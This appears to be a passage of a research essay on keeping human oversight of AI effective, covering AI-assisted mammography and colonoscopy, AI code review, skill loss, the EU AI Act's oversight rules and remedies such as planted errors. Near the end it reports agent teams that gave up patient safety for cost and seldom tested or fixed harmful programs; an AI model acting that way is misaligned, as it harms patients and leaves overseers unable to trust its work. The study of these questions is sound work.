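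In a better test, researchers would privately ask each team member whom they would consult about, say, 20 specific topics, and then check who can answer questions about those topics. Austin's 2003 study of a sporting goods company similarly measured the accuracy of such beliefs. Researchers could run this test before giving an assistant to a random half of the teams, and again a year later. They could also plant errors that only one member of each team was likely to recognize, and see whether those errors reached that person. None of the workplace studies described here reports such a test.

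Researchers would have to decide whether people may use the assistant during the test. One reason to allow it is that a team loses little by forgetting who knows what if its assistant can name the right person when asked. But Dov's colleagues thought they already understood the refund rule, so they would have had no reason to ask.

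## Checking systems in use: medical screening and code review

Few workplaces count the mistakes they miss. Breast screening programs can count theirs, because many of the cancers they miss are found before the next screening. Software teams also have one person check another's work, but their archives show who commented on which change, not which errors everyone missed.

### Two radiologists for every mammogram

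Many screening programs use double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram (a breast X-ray). In Germany the two work independently, and a consensus conference may settle doubtful cases, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. At Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden, the second radiologist can see the first one's decision. If either flags an image, two radiologists discuss it and decide whether to call the woman back, as *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes. Some people in the Berlin experiments loafed when they could also see a partner's result.

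An AI can replace one of the two readers, or it can decide which mammograms need both. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) took the second approach. The AI scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists.

About nine tenths of the examinations went to one radiologist each, and the rest went to two. At that rate, 100 examinations take about 110 readings instead of 200, or 45 percent fewer readings. In the trial, the measured reduction was 44 percent.

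*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. The researchers later excluded 19 women from the analysis. They counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, summarizes the trial's earlier detection results.

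| | Double reading | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers set out to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20 percent worse on this measure. The results are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more, so they narrowly met this goal. Large and aggressive interval cancers were also less common with AI.

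The improvement in sensitivity comes mostly from the additional cancers found at screening. Radiologists with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Some would have been found at the next screening, perhaps at a later stage, and others might never have harmed the woman. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes the additional cancers as mostly small but invasive, which makes finding them early more likely to help. The trial did not measure deaths or unnecessary diagnoses.

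MASAI is still the strongest evidence that a team can use much less human redundancy without missing more errors. Programs elsewhere have had similar results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that, in a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 while radiologists' reading workload fell by a third. Neither study was a randomized trial, but their agreement with MASAI makes it less likely that the Swedish result was a fluke.

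However, each mammogram in MASAI still had at least two checkers, one of them an AI. The trial supports replacing a second person with a good AI, not removing a check. By the checking formula, the replacement helps if the AI makes fewer errors than a second radiologist, or if its errors overlap less with the first radiologist's. The AI's marks may also have improved the radiologists' own search. The trial tested these effects together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

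### Cancers that the AI does not flag

The overall count of missed cancers is weak evidence of how carefully radiologists examine images that the AI rates as low risk. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* used Norwegian data to test the version of the AI used in MASAI. The AI gave its top score to 87 percent of cancers found at screening but only 45 percent of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, a single radiologist would have read the scans with lower scores.

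The 45 percent is also good news, because screening had missed all of these cancers and the AI would have flagged that share for two radiologists to review. Many of the others may have been invisible, or may not have existed yet, when the women were screened. A newer version of the AI gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that people had already found, more than the older version did, but it did no better on interval cancers.

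*Automation bias in action* examined what people do when the AI misses something. Ten experienced British readers judged 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with it. The researchers chose 14 of the cases because the AI had missed a cancer. The readers' median sensitivity on those 14 fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. Any memory of the images should have helped them the second time, so the true effect could be larger.

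But even a drop that large doesn't necessarily make screening worse overall. Suppose an AI flags 90 of 100 visible cancers. If readers' detection rate on the other ten falls from 71 to 39 percent, they miss about three more cancers. Finding an additional 4 percent of the 90 flagged cancers would make up for that. The test also contained far more AI errors than real screening does, which may have confused readers or made them more suspicious than they would be at work.

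Sánchez also describes an experiment by Dratsch and others in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced radiologists and from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced ones. Twelve of the 40 suggestions were wrong, again a far higher rate than in practice. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, physicians did about equally badly when the same wrong advice came from a human expert, so people don't defer only to machines.

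Data from MASAI could help determine how large this effect is in real screening. Researchers could run the AI afterward on images from the double-reading group, whose radiologists worked without AI, and identify the cancers it scored low. If those radiologists had found more low-scored cancers than the radiologists who worked with AI, the low scores were probably making people less careful.

### Why mammograms are a favorable case

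Breast screening is unusually well suited to this way of working. Every radiologist looks at the same image and answers the same question, whether to call the woman back. Developers can test an AI on many thousands of old images with known diagnoses. Many of the cancers that screening misses are then discovered within two years.

Dov's plan to drop the refund delay has none of these features. An AI that scored code changes for risk might rate his as harmless, because it is a few lines long and passes every test. The change is dangerous because of a fact that Ruth remembers. A second radiologist seldom has private knowledge about the woman in the image, so a program loses little by choosing the second reader based on the image. If the ticket company sent nine tenths of its changes to one reviewer based on such a score, Ruth might never see the change she was needed for.

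Sánchez finds a similar divide within medicine. AI support improved performance in trials where it pointed to a spot in an image, which a doctor can check by looking there. In a trial by Goh and others, 50 physicians worked through complicated written cases. The median score was 76 percent for those with access to GPT-4 and 74 percent for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Sánchez suggests that checking a whole diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one, though this explanation is untested. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a better model's diagnoses are no easier to check.

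The people who ran the trial also planned to count the results. By contrast, hundreds of American hospitals installed a commercial system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. A later study of 38,455 hospital stays found that the system missed two thirds of cases and that about 88 percent of its alarms were false. Doctors and nurses had not noticed how poorly it performed because each of them saw its alarms one patient at a time. A company that lets an AI reviewer approve code could also fail to notice poor performance if nobody counts the errors the reviewer misses.

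### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

MASAI also did not test whether radiologists who work with AI become worse at reading mammograms without it. The closest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark possible growths on the live video. Doctors' performance is usually measured by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomized trials in which the rate was 44.7 percent with AI and 36.7 percent without it.

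Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centers in the three months before and the three months after the centers introduced such a system in late 2021. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648). The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

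The doctors may have come to rely on the AI's marks and searched less thoroughly when there were none. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the AI's effect from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Osmani also doubts that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

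Zhou adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The patients also differed between the two periods, but not always in a way that would explain the drop. For example, the later period included more men, and doctors find adenomas more often in men. Advanced adenomas matter most for preventing cancer, and the number found per examination hardly changed.

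Another figure weakens the case that AI was the main cause. Healthcare in Europe's *Using AI support makes endoscopists lose skills, study finds* reports that in the later period the same centers found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations with AI, compared with 28.4 percent without it a few months earlier, though the difference is small enough to be chance. If AI normally raises detection, something else may have lowered it for everyone, such as the heavier workload. Or the doctors may have begun to search less in all their examinations, with the AI only partly making up for it.

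Two other studies followed doctors for longer and found no decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 Norwegian doctors perform a total of 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters, rather than an adenoma, so the percentages below can be compared within a country but not between countries.

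| Doctors | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced Norwegian doctors while they used it. Their detection rate without AI also rose afterwards, but almost entirely because the doctors with the lowest rates did few of the later examinations. Of the seven doctors, two improved, three got worse and two stayed about the same. For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with a drop of up to about five points.

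The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the time of the last measurement, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. However, a Japanese hospital put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, and detection in the other rooms did not decline, according to *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025). Using AI part of the time is therefore not always harmful. Pedersen and colleagues note, though, that doctors also improve with practice over three years, which could hide some loss of skill.

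In reply to letters about the Polish study, its researchers described it as hypothesis-generating. That seems right, since one short observational study found a drop and two longer ones did not. None of the three had a control group of doctors who never used AI. One of the letters, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), recommends that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular work with the AI turned off. A hospital that did both would know whether its own doctors were getting worse, without relying on results from Poland or Norway.

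### What code review is for

Software developers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reads and comments on before it becomes part of the shared code. The colleague may find a defect, but also learns what the change does and why, and the author learns from the colleague. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025) warns that full automation of code review leaves out this transfer of knowledge, along with team awareness and shared ownership of the code.

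A developer who skips a code review may have to repair that code two years later. Reading mammograms has no close equivalent, because skipping one costs the radiologist a little practice, but colleagues won't need to ask about that image next month.

Suppose Ruth makes ten changes to the refund code, and one of her four colleagues, picked at random, reviews each change. On average, 3.8 of the four will have read at least one change. If an AI takes over eight of the ten reviews, the average falls to about 1.8. Even if the AI caught every defect in those eight changes, fewer people at the company would know how refunds work.

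*Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* proposes a process that resembles MASAI's. An AI reviews the change, and the programmer who wrote it makes the corrections. Someone on the team then decides whether the change is important or complicated enough to need a human reviewer as well. This saves labor on routine changes but depends on that person recognizing which changes are routine.

### What happens to AI-written changes

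Much of the evidence comes from public projects on GitHub, a website where developers store and review code. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found that 90.6 percent of pull requests by AI agents had no recorded review comments. Pull requests by Copilot averaged 1.31 comments from people and 1.25 from bots, while those by Codex averaged 0.05 and 0.02. A reviewer can read and approve a change without commenting, so pull requests with no comments may still have been reviewed.

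*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that projects reviewed agents' changes less often than people's, although the gap was shrinking. In every month studied, the median agent-written change was merged faster than the median human-written one. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found faster merging but described the difference as small or negligible. A study by Duma and others, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found that when people do take part, they often steer the agent instead of reviewing its code independently. Someone who has been directing the agent is less likely to question the plan.

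*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analyzed 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects and found that when human reviewers discussed AI-written code, they exchanged 11.8 percent more rounds of comments than they did on code written by people. This is consistent with faster merging if many simple changes go through without discussion and the rest take more work. It is unknown whether developers choose the right changes to discuss. The projects are public, and many may have only one or two active developers, so a company's payments team could behave differently.

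In the same study, developers adopted 16.6 percent of the code review suggestions from AI agents, compared with 56.5 percent of those from people. The AI suggestions they adopted increased the size and complexity of the code more than the human ones did. The low adoption rate is partly a sign of healthy skepticism, but developers who reject most AI suggestions may also reject some important ones.

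Experiments show more clearly whether AI comments help people find defects. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed code either from scratch or starting from an automated review. When they started from the automated review, they accepted 89 percent of the issues it raised and concentrated on the lines it pointed to. They found more low-severity issues than reviewers without AI, but not more high-severity ones, and they saved no time.

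That study used a 2024 version of ChatGPT, and a current model would surely find more of the serious defects itself. But highlighted lines may draw reviewers' attention just as strongly when the model is better. Something similar happened to the British mammogram readers, who found fewer of the cancers that the AI had failed to mark.

*Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) found that pull requests took longer to close after a company introduced an AI reviewer, perhaps because developers were fixing the problems it flagged. Most developers thought the tool improved the code, but some worried that it missed critical issues a person would catch. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports that developers in an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests acted on many automated comments but also reported faulty and irrelevant ones.

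None of these measures corresponds to the interval cancer. Comments, merge times and adopted suggestions describe the review, not the defects it missed. Later fixes come closest because they involve defects that review missed, but like a workplace's other records of its own errors, they leave out whatever nobody noticed. To learn what reviewers catch when the AI doesn't, a company would have to plant defects that the AI is known to miss, or have some people review a sample of changes without seeing the AI's comments.

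### Who still understands the code

Software researchers have a measure of how widely a team's knowledge is spread. The truck factor is the number of developers who would have to leave before a project was in serious trouble. A common method, described in *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025), works as follows:

1. Use the record of who wrote what to identify the experts on each file.
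2. Remove the developer who is an expert on the most files.
3. Repeat until more than half of the files have no expert left.

A project's truck factor is the smallest number of developers whose departure would leave it in serious trouble. According to *The Substrate Collapse* (2026), the truck factor was two or less in about two thirds of 133 popular projects. Many projects therefore depended on very few people well before AI agents wrote code.

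The method assumes that people understand the code they write. *The Substrate Collapse* argues that AI-written code breaks this assumption, because a developer can now be recorded as the author of code they have never studied. The truck factor could therefore stay the same or rise while fewer people understand the project.

In the small study *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), 33 students had AI agents write both the specification and the code for an application. Afterward, 58 percent disagreed that they could explain any part of the code to a colleague, and 55 percent said they could not modify it without the agent. Those who had read more of the agent's code tended to know it better. The students estimated their own knowledge and were not tested on it, and they had less reason than professionals to learn code they would soon abandon.

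Developers at work may stay more involved. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an analysis of 508 agent-generated files in which people made 83.2 percent of the recorded changes. People who wrote those changes themselves probably had to understand at least part of each file, but the record doesn't distinguish their changes from ones they had an assistant write.

At the ticket company, Dov might have an assistant rewrite the whole refund module and submit it under his own name. If Ruth then left, the module would still have an expert as measured by the truck factor, and anyone who looked up its author would ask Dov why Northbank's refunds wait until morning.

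## What this means for overseeing AI over the long run

If Ruth leaves the ticket company, it can hire another good programmer, but that person may still approve a faulty refund rule. Overseeing an AI is something a group does, and it takes more than one person's skill. When an AI makes a mistake that isn't obvious, a team usually catches it only if:

- someone sees the output
- that person knows enough to doubt it
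- they know which colleague can settle the doubt
- they are willing to raise it

An expert can sometimes settle a doubt alone, but in the refund case nobody could, because Ruth and Dov each knew only half the answer.

### How oversight can weaken while results improve

If each of these four steps succeeds 75 percent of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded, the team catches 0.75⁴, or about 32 percent, of the AI's serious mistakes. If every rate falls to 60 percent, the team catches only about 13 percent, even though no single rate has fallen drastically.

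If the AI improves over the same period, from 40 serious mistakes per 1,000 changes to 10, the number that reach customers falls from about 27 to 9. A manager who looks at that figure will conclude that the arrangement works well, and for the moment it does. The team's weaker ability to catch mistakes shows up only when the AI meets something unfamiliar, such as several banks changing their software at once, and again makes 40 mistakes per 1,000 changes. About 35 of them now reach customers, compared with 27 before.

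Some evidence suggests that people are seeing less of what an AI does. Anthropic compared its staff's sessions with the coding agent Claude Code in February and August 2025. The longest run of actions the agent took without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2 on average, and the number of human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. One engineer compared this to Google Maps, which he first used only for unfamiliar routes and now uses for his daily commute. But most staff still check a lot, and more than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work.

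People may also read less of the material that would help them doubt an answer. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), software engineers reported reading documentation less often when they used AI. Newcomers who take most of their questions to an assistant have fewer chances to learn whom to ask.

AI assistants could make people more or less likely to speak up. If the assistant and a senior colleague have both approved a change, a junior maintainer who doubts it has to contradict both of them. But the better intensive care teams voiced more doubts after consulting their ventilator.

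### The paradox of supervision

Anthropic's engineers described a problem the company calls the "paradox of supervision." Using Claude well requires supervising it, which takes coding skills that may fade when Claude does the coding. One engineer worried more about being unable to use AI safely than about being unable to work alone.

Experienced people might lose skills they have, and newcomers might never acquire them. The evidence that experienced people lose skills is thin. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes the field evidence as one contested observational study (the Polish colonoscopy study), lessons from aviation, and some small or correlational findings. Some engineers at Anthropic weren't worried about losing skills. One said his were certainly fading but "could come back if they ever needed to." A senior engineer said they mostly used AI where they already knew what the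 answer should look like, an ability they had developed by programming the hard way. Someone who starts their career with an assistant may not get the chance to develop that ability.

### An experiment on learning with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether AI help keeps people from learning something new. They paid 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none had used before. A randomly chosen half could use an assistant built on GPT-4o that could see their code and write the full solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz without AI on finding bugs, reading code and the ideas behind the library.

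People who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 than people who had not (0.74 standard deviations, p = 0.01). InfoQ (2026) gives the averages as 50 percent with AI and 67 percent without it, so the "17 percent" in many accounts of the study means percentage points. The AI group was not significantly faster, though everyone in it finished both tasks and four of the 26 people without AI did not.

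The gap between people with and without AI was largest on questions about finding bugs, which is the skill closest to checking an AI's work. People without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own, which is probably how they learned. More than half the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, though InfoQ calls them mostly junior. People without AI did better at every level of experience.

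Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings to see how people used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it repeatedly fix or verify their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
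| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 86% | 24 |

These groups are very small, and people chose how to use the assistant, so stronger programmers may simply have asked better questions. The researchers also told everyone to work as fast as they could and gave the quiz right afterward, so the experiment measures what people learn in an hour under time pressure. That may differ from what they learn in a year on the job.

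### Later tests

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) later tested the same concern in *(Im)Paired Programming*, where 54 computer science students built a small web game. Some worked with an agent that edited their code, and the others with a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. Students with the agent built a more accurate game in less time. They scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code, but still preferred the agent.

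With the agent, students who knew little about web programming handed in code as accurate as that of students who knew a lot, but they understood it less well. So finished code doesn't reliably show who understands it.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomized trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. AI improved their results at first, but people then did worse without it and were more likely to give up. That could matter for oversight because finding subtle errors often takes patience.

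AI help doesn't always get in the way of learning. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised 211 people's scores on later tests taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. It went mainly to people who had asked for explanations, so the effect seems to depend largely on whether people still do the thinking.

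AI-assisted code isn't necessarily harder for colleagues to take over, either. In an experiment by Borg (2025) with 151 participants, nearly all of them professionals, some developers added a feature to an application with or without AI. Others then extended that code without AI, and whether the first group had used AI made no significant difference. This is good news for whoever inherits Dov's code, as long as the code contains everything they need.

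None of these experiments followed a working team for years or counted the errors it caught. Fan points out a similar gap in data on AI use, which records what people produce with AI but not what they could do without it. A company that tracks only finished work can't tell whether its staff are learning less.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, including some used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. A tool that maintains ticket refunds would probably not count as high-risk.

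Under the law's text, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people who oversee a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- stop it safely

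A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd from camera images. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Those exceptions could cover many of the cases where a wrong match does the most harm.

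None of these oversight rules apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification. They will apply to AI built into products from August 2, 2028, according to a statement by EU governments in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*.

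### Whether two people make two checks

The word "separately" suggests that each person should form their own judgment. But according to an explanatory passage of the Act, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, one of the two can be the person operating the system, and automatic logs of their verifications could be sufficient.

The operator has already seen the machine's match. If the second person can also see that the operator confirmed it, their situation resembles the Berlin experiment, in which people checked less when they worked after a partner who made almost no mistakes. A log that lists both names doesn't show whether the second person studied the faces for a minute or clicked "confirm" at once.

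Even two careful people may make the same mistake, because a face that looks enough like the suspect's for the machine to mismatch it may well fool both of them. This makes the second check less valuable, but two people still do better than one unless sharing the job makes both much less careful.

The rule also leads to more correct matches being rejected, because either person can reject one. If each wrongly rejects 10 percent of correct matches, independently, together they reject 19 percent. That may be acceptable if it protects people from wrongful arrest.

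*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses tests that range from simple checklists to expensive measurements of how well oversight works. A checklist could confirm that two trained people signed off on every biometric match. To find out whether they are checking the matches, an inspector would have to mix in known false ones and count how many both people confirm. Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require such a count, or any proof that overseers can still catch errors after five years of working with the system.

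### Ways to keep people able to check

Companies could try several things to preserve their oversight capacity, but few of them have been through a good test.

| Remedy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Regular work without AI | Proposed; some engineers already do it |
| AI that gives hints instead of answers | Tested on students, with good results |
| Rotating duties | Proposed on the basis of a simulation |
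| Naming who is responsible | Tested on people, with mixed results, and on AI agents, where it often helped |
| Planting errors | In use at airports; proposed for teams that work with AI |
| AI that passes on colleagues' knowledge | Prototype; nobody has measured the benefit |

Some engineers at Anthropic occasionally solve a problem themselves even when they know Claude could do it. One said this "helps me keep myself sharp," though that is only the engineer's own impression.

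A company might find it hard to enforce compulsory practice without AI. In a pilot for Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after a stricter warning. The research nonprofit METR (2026), which studies AI's effect on programmers' productivity, reports that more developers now decline to join its experiment because they don't want to work without AI.

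It may be easier to change how the AI helps. Fan describes a trial by Bastani and others with about 1,000 high-school students. A standard chatbot improved their practice results by 48 percent but lowered their scores on a later exam, taken without AI, by 17 percent. A version that gave hints instead of solutions improved practice results by 127 percent and caused no detectable loss on the exam. *Agents That Teach* (2026) proposes a similar way to bring learning back into programming with AI. However, adults with a deadline may have less patience for hints than students do.

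If Dov and Ruth swapped duties for a month, as in the rotations Edward Anderson suggests, both would learn something. But each rotation also makes the team's understanding of who knows what out of date, so the maintainers should talk it through as a team, much as the more successful groups did in the 2007 assembly experiment.

Naming someone as responsible seems to do little by itself, judging by the reminders that Kupfer and colleagues tested. Individual feedback worked better in the Berlin experiments.

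Planted errors would make such feedback possible and could also show where oversight fails. The ticket company could put an error in a rule that only Ruth understands, then check whether the reviewer opens the file, doubts the rule, asks Ruth about it and reports the problem.

A small team would need years to narrow down its catch rate, though. If it catches 15 of 20 planted errors, its true rate could be anywhere from about 53 to 89 percent. If it catches 75 of 100, the range shrinks to between 66 and 82 percent, but planting 100 errors at two a month takes more than four years. Companies with many teams could pool their results, but then they wouldn't know which teams are weak.

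The November 2026 proposal *Hivemind* describes a way to share knowledge between colleagues who no longer talk. Each employee has a private store of what their AI assistant has recorded, and the assistants query one another. In the paper's example, Alice has trouble with a login system. Without interrupting Bob, her assistant retrieves the reasoning he recorded when he solved the same problem three months earlier, and tells her that it came from him. A central server helps the assistants find each other but does not hold the knowledge, because people may share less if their employer can see everything they contribute.

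Alice sees Bob's name, so she also learns whom to ask next time, which many assistants would not tell her. But Bob learns nothing from the exchange. If Dov got Ruth's reason for the refund rule this way, he might still think of Southbank while reading it, but Ruth would hear about Southbank only if he told her. Having the assistant suggest that he tell her would be a small change.

### The case for leaving the checking to AI

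All of these remedies take time or effort, and they may preserve skills that people no longer need. One engineer at Anthropic objected that worries about getting rusty assume programming will go back to the way it was, and he doubts it will. Most programmers no longer understand in detail how a computer manages its memory, because programming languages now handle it, and few companies regret that change.

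An AI checker can also read every line of every change, whereas people get bored and are poor at watching for rare errors. In Swedish breast screening, AI replaced most second readings, and radiologists did not miss more cancers. AI checkers are easier to test, too. A company could test one on 1,000 planted faults overnight, but testing a team on that many at two a month would take about 40 years.

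This argument is strong for errors that someone can describe in advance. A programming language has precise rules, so engineers can test whether the software that translates it follows them. A request like "Make refunds faster" has no such rules, and whether a change is a mistake may depend on something the company never wrote down.

AI checkers can also fail much as human teams do. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single Claude agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

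No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and catching 95 percent of those cases meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if the program discharged the other 73 at $500 each, the average cost would be $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide how much safety to give up for lower costs.

The teams generally gave up more than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the sepsis detection rate of the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, and 5 points or less with the two weaker models. But in a second task, a news recommender that had to balance popularity against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A more capable model therefore does not reliably solve the problem, and a company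 can't test one agent to predict how a team of agents will behave.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. Accounting for these three behaviors removed 84 percent of the single agent's advantage in the sepsis task, but a smaller share in the news task.

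Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Neither did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety. Naming one coder as safety lead, with the power to change any file, helped more. In the sepsis task, teams with a lead caught 26 points more of the cases than ordinary teams, averaged over the models, although the effect was uneven for two of the five models. Teams that also had written safety requirements caught 32 points more, and this combination was the most reliable.

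The explanation calls for some caution. Another Claude model judged the agents' behavior from their transcripts, and knowing how each run had turned out could have influenced its judgments. The experiments used only Claude models, and the teams included no people. Because the two goals conflicted, a program that missed more sepsis cases was also cheaper, so the gap reflects a choice as well as carelessness. Still, the results are evidence that a company can't make its AI checking safe just by adding more agents.

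At the ticket company, a safety lead agent might test the whole refund process, whereas the coding agents had each tested only their own part. It would still need written safety requirements that explain why Northbank's refunds wait until morning, and only Ruth can write those. Someone also has to choose which faults to plant when testing the AI checkers. If an assistant draws up the list from the code alone, it will probably leave out Northbank's double payments, because the code doesn't include the reason for the wait.
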